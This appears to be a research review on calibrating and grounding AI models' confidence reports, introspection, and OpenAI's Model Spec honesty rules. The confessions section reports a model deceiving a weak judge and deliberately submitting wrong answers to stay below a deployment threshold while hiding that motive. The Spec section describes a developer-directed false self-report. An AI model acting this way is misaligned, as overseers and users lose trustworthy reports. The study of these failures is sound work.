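The formula prevents the model from learning to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with the probability p that the answer is right. An answer with p = 0.667 earns 0.444 on average, while the deliberate error earns 0.

Without the y at the start, the same honest answer would earn −0.222 and the deliberate error would earn more. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the deliberate error can earn more even when the y is included. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn only 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193.

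The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They also tested it on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
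| Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower with the calibration reward (62.1%) than without it (63.0%). Training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace the training. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A standing instruction to "think carefully about how sure you are" is therefore a weak substitute for training.

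### Models that never write a low figure

Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model actually writes. If a model writes 95% almost every time, training gets few chances to find out that 20% would sometimes have scored better. Wang and colleagues show that the push toward or away from a figure is proportional to how often the model already writes it:

push on figure i = πᵢ × (expected reward of i − average expected reward)

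Here πᵢ is the probability of writing figure i. If a model writes "20%" in one of every thousand replies, the push toward 20% shrinks by a factor of a thousand, however good an answer 20% would be.

Qwen3 8B showed this effect after training with the calibration reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is CalibSFT, a round of training on example responses before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times. Each response then gets a target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and its own result, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The researchers use equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that low targets are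 no longer rare. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

The next table shows results for Qwen3 8B on eight mathematics tests, the subject of the training, and eight unfamiliar tests of general reasoning.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
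| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |
| Calibration reward alone | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar tests, but it made the model's confidence figures less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A user would see lower percentages and have less idea which answers to check. Adding the calibration reward fixed this, and starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for all five reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried.

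### Teaching Gemma to report its own consistency

Cacioli encountered the shortage of low figures in a simpler experiment with Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli wanted to get from one reply the information that otherwise takes ten answers to the same question. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten.

Cacioli preregistered a plan to train Gemma only on the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it errors. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets. After training, the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, the attempt had failed and the project should stop.

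Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back in, which was not part of the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from matching targets to questions and not from practice with the format.

The rescued model gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% in almost every reply, but answers marked 95% were right only 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Its accuracy was still down, at 49.7%. On MMLU, which was not in the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because this version came after a failed test and used one small model and one training run.

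### Training reports about decisions

Training can also target reports about how a model decides. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hidden preferences that they could check. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and drew five random weights for each, for features such as ceiling height. The character always prefers the option with the higher weighted total:

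score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, and compared the replies with the weights worked out from the models' actual choices.

GPT-4o's reports correlated with those weights at 0.54 (1 would be a perfect match). Reports from the original GPT-4o, which lacked the preferences, correlated at 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

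This second round also helped with preferences that the researchers had not planted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for 100 new characters. Common sense may account for part of both figures, since it could shape the model's choices as well as its reports. The test also covered only one type of decision, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could explain how it picked 1632 over 1802.

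### Training a model to explain its computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used experiments on a network to determine which of its explanations were correct. In one task, which resembles the hint test, Qwen3 8B received multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: B", and the researchers recorded whether removing the line changed its answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

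| Model making the prediction | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen | 58.1% | 54.1% |

The figures are the shares of predictions that were exactly right. Before training, Qwen rarely acknowledged that a hint made a difference. Afterwards it predicted the hints' effect far better than Llama did, which suggests that it used something Llama lacked. Self-simulation could be enough to explain this, because Qwen can partly work out what it would answer without the hint.

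On a third task, however, describing what makes a given feature in Llama 3.1 8B active, having similar activations mattered more than being the same model. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, while two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3 8B scored 70.3.

Li and colleagues also train the explainer to describe a frozen copy of the model. If a company put the trained explainer into a product, its explanations would strictly be about the model as it was before that training.

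### Confessions

Training that rewards a model for looking successful can also reward it for hiding failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After GPT-5 Thinking has answered, a system message prompts it to write a second text, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward scores only the confession's honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

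In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, for instance, it would have concealed or missed 11% of the violations.

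The training worked even when the model could fool the judge. On the word-count task, a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to deceive the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it confessed nearly every time it had failed. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that the truth is easier to support with evidence than an elaborate lie.

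Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Honesty training can't fix that, so it wouldn't have helped a coding agent that believed a rollback was impossible.

The model had more trouble reporting its motives than its actions. In one test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit. By the researchers' measure, the trained model did worse on this test than the untrained one.

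### Better guesses or better access

The Brier score depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, not on how the model arrived at that confidence. A model could learn that it usually gets founding years right and obscure street details wrong, then set its confidence by topic, without using anything that happened while it produced the answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat both calibration and trained self-description as consistency between what a model reports and how it behaves. A model can meet that standard by guessing well or by introspecting.

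Several results fit the guessing explanation. Xiao and colleagues found that training a model to predict correctness gave it no advantage in judging its own answers. A version of Llama trained with ConfTuner gave better-calibrated confidence ratings for GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o did, with an average calibration error of 0.097 against 0.164. The comparison is a little unfair because only Llama was trained for the task, but it shows that one model can give a useful confidence figure for another model's answers.

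The second model in Damani and colleagues' experiment is a closer comparison because it started from the same network and was given the reasoning. It nearly matched the self-reports on HotpotQA but separated right from wrong answers less well on unfamiliar questions (0.58 against 0.68). The self-reports might have done better because the answering model has access to its own activations, because it writes out an analysis of its uncertainty, or because reinforcement learning keeps adjusting its confidence figures as its answers improve.

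The Gemma experiment is also ambiguous. Before training, a probe on Gemma's middle layers could separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.837, so the network contained information that its stated confidence did not reflect. Training may have enabled Gemma to use that information in its replies. It may equally have taught Gemma which kinds of trivia question it gets wrong, and Cacioli does not claim that the model gained a new capacity to monitor itself.

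The best evidence for real access comes from reports that models were not trained to give. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the hidden-preference experiment with Qwen3 32B, training it only on choices. Early in training, its choices matched the planted preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). With more training on choices alone, the correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.83. This rise and the overlap between the weights used for choosing and for reporting suggest that a model can learn to give grounded reports without being taught what to say. However, the Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or fewer did not learn this from the same training.

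The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to look up 1632, as long as the figure is well calibrated. It matters more to a user who has ten founding years from the same assistant and wants to know which one is wrong. A guess based on the topic would give all ten the same figure, while a signal from the individual answers could single one out. The distinction also matters if the assistant describes its figure as a reading of its network, because calibration training doesn't support that claim.

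Unfamiliar questions are the clearest test of a learned guess, because the patterns behind it may no longer hold. Most of the models trained with a Brier score were worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. One exception was ConfTuner's version of Qwen, which was even worse calibrated on the familiar ones. Users usually can't tell which kind of question they have asked. Damani and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar tests, their trained model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. Such a model might answer a question with 1632 at 80% confidence in one chat, and answer the same question with 1802 at 60% confidence in another. Either figure would look reasonable to a user who saw only one of the chats.

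## What published rules ask of a model

Before a company can train a model to handle requests for self-reports, it has to decide what a good reply is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out such decisions in public, mostly as direct instructions to the model. The version cited here, dated 27 October 2025, has detailed rules on uncertainty, honesty and hidden reasoning. A revision published on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document and changed some rules.

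### How instructions rank

The 2025 Spec gave every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules ranked highest, and nobody could override them. System rules, which only OpenAI could set, came next, followed by developer instructions, user instructions and guidelines. A standing instruction in a user's settings would rank as a user instruction, and one that an outside company writes for its own app as a developer instruction.

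OpenAI's own rules had levels too, and the two lowest were guidelines and user-level rules. A guideline could be overridden implicitly, while a user-level rule could be overridden only by an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asked the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrode the guideline against swearing. The advice on expressing uncertainty was a guideline, and the rule against lying was a user-level rule.

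When two instructions at the same level conflicted, the model was to follow the later one. If the Tartu user wrote "just the year this time", the assistant could leave out the percentage. When a developer and a user disagreed, the model had to follow the developer, but normally without hiding the conflict. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the approved reply, the model says it can't answer in miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counted as misleading the user. By the same logic, an assistant whose developer had banned percentages should have told the Tartu user that it couldn't give one.

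The Spec also required a model that couldn't fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly, then try to follow the remaining instructions. This rule applies to a request for "the actual steps you took". The assistant can't observe how its network arrived at 1632, so it should admit that and still give the year.

### Uncertainty in words

The 2025 Spec told the model to express uncertainty in ordinary language by default, with phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asked for them. OpenAI advised the model to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This mattered more when the model was less certain or a mistake would do more harm.

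OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes, without putting numbers on them. The values in this table are invented to show what the order implies.

| Outcome, from best to worst | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 4 |
| Hedged right answer | 3 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −6 |

If an answer is right with probability p, the model can expect these values on average:

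confident answer: 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

hedged answer: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

Giving no answer is always worth 0. With these values, a confident answer is best when p is above 0.8, a hedged answer is best between 0.4 and 0.8, and no answer is best below 0.4. If a confident mistake is worth −26 instead of −6, as it might be with a drug dose, hedging remains best until p reaches 0.96.

The model still needs an estimate of p to use the ranking. Choosing between "it was 1632" and "I think it was 1632" takes the same kind of judgment as choosing between 95% and 70%, so preferring words to numbers doesn't make the report better grounded. It does avoid false precision, which OpenAI discouraged elsewhere too. Asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the model could answer "over 100" or "100-150", but "127" was a violation. A confidence of "92%" suggests similar precision,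 which few of the models tested so far could justify.

A hedge did not excuse a made-up answer either. In another example, a user asked for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", which a simple program can compute but a model is unlikely to have memorised. In the approved reply, the model said it was unsure and recommended a suitable tool. Putting "I believe it's" before a wrong hash was still a violation, though a milder one than stating the wrong hash outright.

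### Honesty about confidence and actions

Under the rule against lying, the model could not make intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also had to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find the facts surprising or consequential.

A confabulation involves no intent to deceive, so an assistant that writes 95% out of habit is not lying in this sense. In the forum post about confidence percentages, ChatGPT admitted that its figures were not calibrated, but only after the poster asked. Under the duty to be forthright, it should still have volunteered this, because it matters to anyone who uses such figures to decide which answers to check.

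The same duty covers the Tartu assistant's statement that it had checked the date, because that is a claim about an action.

### Whether a request for a number permits an invented one

A standing instruction to "give your confidence as a percentage" overrode the default against percentages, because the guideline made an exception for explicit requests. The instruction did not override the honesty rule, which was separate and ranked higher, and the user had not asked for a false number.

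OpenAI illustrated the difference with a user who asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The model may invent an unemployment rate because, in OpenAI's words, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". The Tartu user does have that expectation. They want to know how far to trust 1632, so a made-up percentage would not help them, and they have given no sign of wanting one.

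Here is how the 2025 rules would apply to four invented instructions:

| Instruction from the user | What the user expects | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "Give your confidence as a percentage" | A sincere estimate | The model's best estimate, with any important limits |
| "Give a percentage, even if it's a rough guess" | A sincere guess | A guess, presented as one |
| "Write a scene where a robot reports its certainty" | Fiction | Any figure |
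| "Write 95% after every answer, whatever the question" | A fixed label | 95%, because the user explicitly asked for it |

The first row is the hard one because the boundary between an estimate and an invention is unclear. People who ask a friend "how sure are you, in per cent?" don't expect a measurement, and a rough figure is an honest reply. The intervention experiments also showed that some models' stated confidence depends partly on an internal evaluation of the answer. The rules therefore didn't require the assistant to refuse. The figure becomes an invention when the assistant attributes it to a source it didn't use, for example by writing that its network computed 95% or that it was right in 19 of 20 test runs.

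The last row is less harmless when the instruction comes from a developer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. OpenAI's approved reply to a user who asks is that Fred isn't sure. The model could therefore give a false self-report if a developer explicitly told it to, although OpenAI warned that misleading people with the output might violate its usage policies. An app could presumably show a fixed 95% confidence in the same way, and users couldn't tell from the reply that the number was fixed.

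Many apps require replies in a fixed format, such as a form with a field for confidence. OpenAI told the model to use a format's built-in way of refusing, if there was one, when it couldn't answer properly within the format. Developers who want honest confidence figures can similarly let the field accept "unknown", so the model can use that when it has no figure to give.

### Hidden reasoning and consciousness

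The 2025 Spec treated a hidden chain of thought as privileged information. OpenAI's reasons for not showing it, except possibly as a summary, were that it may contain material that breaks the Spec's rules, such as a draft of a forbidden answer, and that competitors could benefit from seeing it. The rule on privileged information was a root rule, so no standing instruction could override it. The rule also covered paraphrases detailed enough to reconstruct the text from.

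An assistant could therefore have its reasoning in its context and still not be allowed to give the user "the actual steps". The Spec also called for the model to explain its thinking clearly, but didn't specify how much explanation would amount to a reconstruction. One sentence about having compared 1632 with 1802 seems safe, but a step-by-step account might not be.

The assistant was not entitled to make up other steps to keep its reasoning confidential. OpenAI ranked refusing above lying, though it ranked lying above revealing confidential information. It allowed lies only as a last resort, either to protect information that higher-level instructions had explicitly marked as confidential or when the user was clearly acting in bad faith. Neither condition applies when someone wants to know how the assistant worked out when a university was founded. The assistant could decline to share its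 reasoning and instead offer a justification that the user can check.

OpenAI told the model not to claim confidently that it was or wasn't conscious, and not to raise the subject unprompted. If a user pressed it, the model was to acknowledge that people still debate the question. OpenAI's examples of bad replies included a flat denial and a claim to be conscious based on the model's ability to introspect on its own computations. OpenAI said it chose this default for practical reasons. The advice still allows ordinary confidence reports such as "probably 1632", which are not claims about experience.

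### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The honesty value includes being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

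Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is fundamentally the same. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and guidelines are still weak defaults. If the honesty rule is still at the same level, the argument about invented figures still holds.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can follow people's preferences. Newsroom America doesn't mention the default against percentages or the ranking of answers. Either could have been dropped or reworded, so anyone relying on them would need to check the current text.

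One passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version is relevant to standing instructions. It says the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information, but should not treat its prediction of their decision as the decision itself. The Tartu user might prefer a link to a history of the university after learning the 95% is only a rough estimate. The assistant can point this out, but it shouldn't silently drop the percentage on the assumption that the user would agree.

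### Context and memories

The revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added a section called "Consider context carefully", on the use of past conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article for IT professionals, describes the section's main rules. One is that the model must not claim that something has been stored, deleted or forgotten if it doesn't know this. An unfounded "I'll remember that" would break this rule.

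The model should also distinguish between what a user said and what it inferred. A saved note that the user "is interested in Estonia" may be the model's conclusion from one question about Tartu, and the model shouldn't present it as something the user said. If someone asks for a percentage once, the model shouldn't treat that as a standing instruction unless the user makes it one. Preferences that the model infers from context can never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

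Some of these rules are hard to follow, such as the rule that a model should answer fully and correctly when users ask how it used context. KIberblick suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalised an answer. The model can list the notes in its context, but it must also identify which of them changed the answer. In the hint tests, models often failed to mention a cue that had changed theirs, so a fluent explanation would not show that the model had passed. A better check would be to delete a note, ask the original question again several times, and see whether the answers change.

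### How far the models follow the rules

Both versions of the Spec include a warning that OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect it. KIberblick quotes the new version's wording as "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The warning doesn't indicate how often the models break the rules or which rules they break most.

Compliance with some rules would be fairly easy to measure. A grader could count replies that contain a percentage nobody asked for, or check each "I've saved that" against the product's log. Honesty about confidence is harder to measure because a sincere 95% and a habitual 95% look the same in a single reply. Even good calibration over many replies would not show that the figures came from the source the assistant named.

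## Comparing compliance, refusal, caveats and proxy estimates

OpenAI's rules forbid an assistant from inventing a source for its confidence figure, but they allow several ways to answer the Tartu user's standing instruction. Here are seven possible replies to the request for a percentage.

| Reply | What the Tartu user might read |
|---|---|
| Give the report as asked | "Confidence: 95%" |
| Refuse | "I can't give a confidence figure." |
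| Comply with a caveat each time | "Confidence: 95%, but I can make mistakes, so please check important facts." |
| Explain the limit once, then comply | An explanation in the first reply, then "Estimate: 95%" |
| Use a coarse verbal grade | "Fairly sure" |
| Give a labelled proxy estimate | "I got 1632 in nine of ten separate runs." |
| Obtain evidence with a tool | "The university's website gives 1632." |

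### Percentages, grades and refusals

Giving the requested confidence rating takes almost no extra time, and the rating can be informative. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.88.

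The main failure is false precision. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95% for 42% of the questions, but only about 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% for 68% of the questions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available figures, so the difference between 94% and 95% usually means nothing.

People also disagree about what the number measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident" for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One user thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so the user saw no need to check it again.

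A refusal avoids these misreadings. It is the right reply when the user asks for something the assistant cannot find out, such as the probability its network gave to 1632. But refusing to answer "how sure are you?" withholds information that a model like GPT-5.2 could have supplied. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 chatbot users in the United States, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment.

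Coarse verbal grades imply less precision, but they can lose information. Dai and Wang measured the share of the available information about correctness that models' confidence figures preserve, with 1 meaning all of it. Every model scored lowest on a 0–5 scale and highest on a 0–20 scale. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on the 0–5 scale, 0.95 on the 0–20 scale and 0.92 on the usual 0–100 scale. These grades were numerical, so verbal ones might do better or worse.

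*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models trained to express their uncertainty did so about as faithfully in words as in numbers. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to use the expressions of certainty and doubt that are common in large text collections. A phrase like "fairly sure" can therefore reflect habit as much as a figure like "95%" can.

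Grades work best when the user has only two options, such as looking up the year or not. Two grades are then enough, unless the boundary is so low that nearly every answer gets the higher one.

### A caveat every time, or one explanation

A caveat on every answer reaches people who join the conversation late or see only a copied answer. But it looks the same on a solid answer as on a doubtful one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points out that general disclaimers do not tell users which responses to check, and concludes that warnings alone are unlikely to lead users to rely on AI appropriately. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, without making their decisions more accurate.

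People may also stop noticing a repeated caveat, though the direct evidence is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short pieces of advice with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in plain or bold type, or none. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5, and its placement made no significant difference. But the average rating was 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured influence very well. A few participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said a disclaimer made them more confident in the information.

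Explaining the limit once avoids the repetition, and the explanation can be more specific than a caveat: "My percentages are rough estimates. They can help you decide what to check first, but you can't assume that 19 out of 20 answers I mark 95% are right." But people forget. Three weeks and 200 answers later, the Tartu user may read "95%" as a measurement again, and the explanation may no longer be in the model's context.

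A one-word label on each later figure, as in "Estimate: 95%", reminds the user of the explanation. The assistant can repeat the full explanation when something changes, such as when the user starts a new conversation or wants to use the figure to decide which answers to publish unchecked.

### Proxy estimates and tools

A proxy estimate is useful because the user can see where it comes from. The kind that takes the least work uses past results. If a company found that its assistant was right on 85% of the history answers it marked 95% confident, the product could print "answers marked 95% have been right 85% of the time" next to that rating. Once the company has done the test, this adds no work per answer, but the test has to cover similar questions.

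*Is ChatGPT Confident About Its Answer or Just Bluffing?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025) describes a method that uses past results to convey uncertainty without giving a percentage. Three researchers grouped questions with known answers by how well GPT-4o did on them. For a new question, their system reports a set of plausible answers, which is larger if the question belongs to a group on which the model did badly. For symptoms of psoriasis, a common skin disease, the set averaged 1.77 diagnoses. For a rare disease with few distinguishing features, the output was equivalent to "I don't know" because the set contained every possible diagnosis.

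Repeated sampling needs no answer key, but a reasoning model generates a full chain of thought on every run, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each. Their combined score for an answer averages the percentage of runs that gave it and the mean confidence stated in those runs. If two runs both give 1632, with confidences of 90% and 96%, the score is (100 + 93) / 2 = 96.5. If one run gives 1632 at 90% and the other gives 1802, agreement is 50%, and the score for 1632 is (50 + 90) / 2 = 70.

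These scores rank answers, so the product would have to rescale them before a user could read a score of 70 as a 70% probability. On history questions, combining the signals raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.693 with two runs and to 0.716 with eight, so the six extra runs added little.

The label should give the method as well as the figure. "Agreement: nine of ten runs" is clear enough, but "Token probability: 73%" is not, because Kim and Kang found that the probability of the same answer can change greatly with the prompt.

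A tool gives the strongest evidence when a person could look up the answer. Finding 1632 on the university's website is better evidence than any estimate, and the user can open the same page. But a search takes time, the page may be wrong, and the model may misread it.

Indicators of uncertainty can also discourage people from checking. In an experiment from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual tokens as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertainty relation by relation made them click fewer links and search the web less. A proxy estimate should therefore come with an easy way to check the answer.

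### When a proxy saves money

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Checking an answer costs 1, say a minute of the user's time, and always reveals an error. An error that nobody catches costs 10. The total is:

cost = number of checks + 10 × number of uncaught errors

If the assistant marks every answer "95%" and the user checks none, the 20 errors cost 10 × 20 = 200. Checking everything costs 100. If a proxy flags 35 answers, 15 of them wrong, and the user checks only those, five errors are missed and the cost is 35 + 50 = 85.

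If the proxy flags only eight of the 20 wrong answers, along with 20 right ones, the user makes 28 checks and misses 12 errors. Counting each check as 1 and each missed error as 10, the total is 28 + 120 = 148, which is worse than checking everything but better than trusting the constant 95%. With 20 false alarms, the proxy has to catch at least 14 of the 20 errors to beat checking everything.

Checking an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above 10%, because at 10% the expected loss from not checking (10 × 0.1) equals the 1 unit of effort a check takes. The good proxy leaves 65 answers unflagged, and five of those (8%) are wrong, so the user can reasonably skip checking them. The weak proxy leaves 72 unflagged, and 12 of those (17%) are wrong, so the user should check them too.

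If an assistant honestly marked every answer "80%", a user following the same rule would check them all, for a loss of 100 instead of 200. A refusal or a general caveat leads to a loss between 100 and 200, depending on how many answers it prompts the user to check.

The ranking also depends on how much an error costs:

| Cost of an uncaught error | No checks | Check everything | Proxy catching 15 | Proxy catching 8 |
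|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 64 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 85 | 148 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 535 | 1,228 |

The weak proxy is slightly worse than no checks at all when errors do little harm. When errors are very harmful, even the good proxy leads to more than five times the loss of checking everything.

These figures leave out the cost of running the proxy. At an error cost of 10, the good proxy saves 15 over 100 answers compared with checking everything, so it is worth using only if running it costs less than 0.15 per answer. Ten extra runs of a reasoning model could easily exceed that if checking takes only a quick search. The example also assumes that users who check can recognise the right answer, which may not be true of legal or medical questions.

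### Why a blanket denial is also a self-report

An assistant could try to avoid all these problems by writing "I'm a language model, so I have no confidence, no memory and no access to my own states" after every answer. This disclaimer makes three claims about the assistant that need support just as a confidence figure of "95%" does, even though they sound modest.

Blanket denials of memory or grounded confidence can be false. In some products, the assistant has the user's saved notes in its context, which is memory in the ordinary sense. In the open models that researchers have steered, stated confidence partly depends on an internal evaluation of the answer. A model can also deny an internal change it can detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training one small addition to a model's activations raised the model's detection of planted concepts by 75 percentage points without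 more false alarms, so many of its earlier denials had been wrong. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may penalise claims to unusual abilities, or that models default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar, but they tested neither explanation.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for the origin of denials of consciousness in two families of open models. The denials were almost absent from the text collections used for early training, but common in the small set of example conversations developers chose to teach a model to act as an assistant. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence about a model's state only if it refers to that model and depends on that state. Denials and claims of consciousness that come from training examples both fail this test. The measurements cover models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, but the argument applies to any model trained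 to give a fixed answer.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) covers 4,595 conversations in which 115 models were asked to name a writing prompt they would enjoy, respond to it, and then describe what their thinking had been like. In 18% of the conversations, the model answered the last question with a denial. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of its conversations but gave a denial in 85% when asked about its thinking. DeTure concludes that a model trained to misrepresent its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else.

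That conclusion is too strong. It assumes the denials are false, but nobody knows whether the models had anything to describe. The study also didn't test whether the models that denied most were worse at reporting their confidence or what was in their context. A model could have learned a bad habit on one subject without its other reports becoming less accurate.

Removing a model's denials doesn't give it self-knowledge. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as they fit the models that wrote them. Making a model choose between two options recovered some information where a direct question had led only to a denial, but it wasn't generally better than asking directly.

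The assistant can instead deny only what it has grounds to deny. It can say "I can't observe how my network retrieved 1632", a narrow claim supported by how the product works and by experiments on models' explanations. But "I have no idea how reliable this answer is" is usually false, because the assistant can at least tell that the founding year of a well-known university is an easier question than the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

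### Different replies for confidence, reasoning and memory

An assistant can give any of the seven replies when asked for its confidence. For everyday questions, an estimate with a short label and one explanation is a good default. It lets the assistant preserve whatever information the model has without claiming a source it didn't use. A proxy is better if the company has tested one on similar questions, and a tool is better if the user may act on the answer.

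A percentage or grade helps little when a user asks an assistant to explain its reasoning. In "I'm 80% sure I compared two dates", both the figure and the report are uncertain. The assistant should report what is recorded in its context, add a justification that it labels as a justification, and refuse only to describe what happened inside its network.

A proxy can still help here. The product can remove the user's attached travel brochure and rerun the question, just as it can delete a saved note and ask again to test whether the note mattered. "I got 1632 in all five runs without your brochure" is evidence that the model didn't need the brochure, but it doesn't show how the model reached its original answer.

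When a user asks what the assistant remembers, it should usually search with a tool and report what it finds. This is much more helpful than a caveat such as "I may not remember everything". If the user asks where the model learned a date during training, the assistant should say that it can't identify the source and offer to find a current one.

### A full reply to the Tartu user

Suppose the assistant can search the user's past chats and has not used the web. It could write:

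> King Gustavus Adolphus founded the University of Tartu in 1632. I think there's about a 90% chance that this year is correct, but that's a rough estimate, not a measurement. I didn't search the web, and I can't observe how my network came up with the year. The university reopened in 1802, so you may see that date elsewhere. I searched your past chats for "Tartu" and "Estonia" and found nothing.

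Each statement is true for a different reason:

| Statement | What makes it true |
|---|---|
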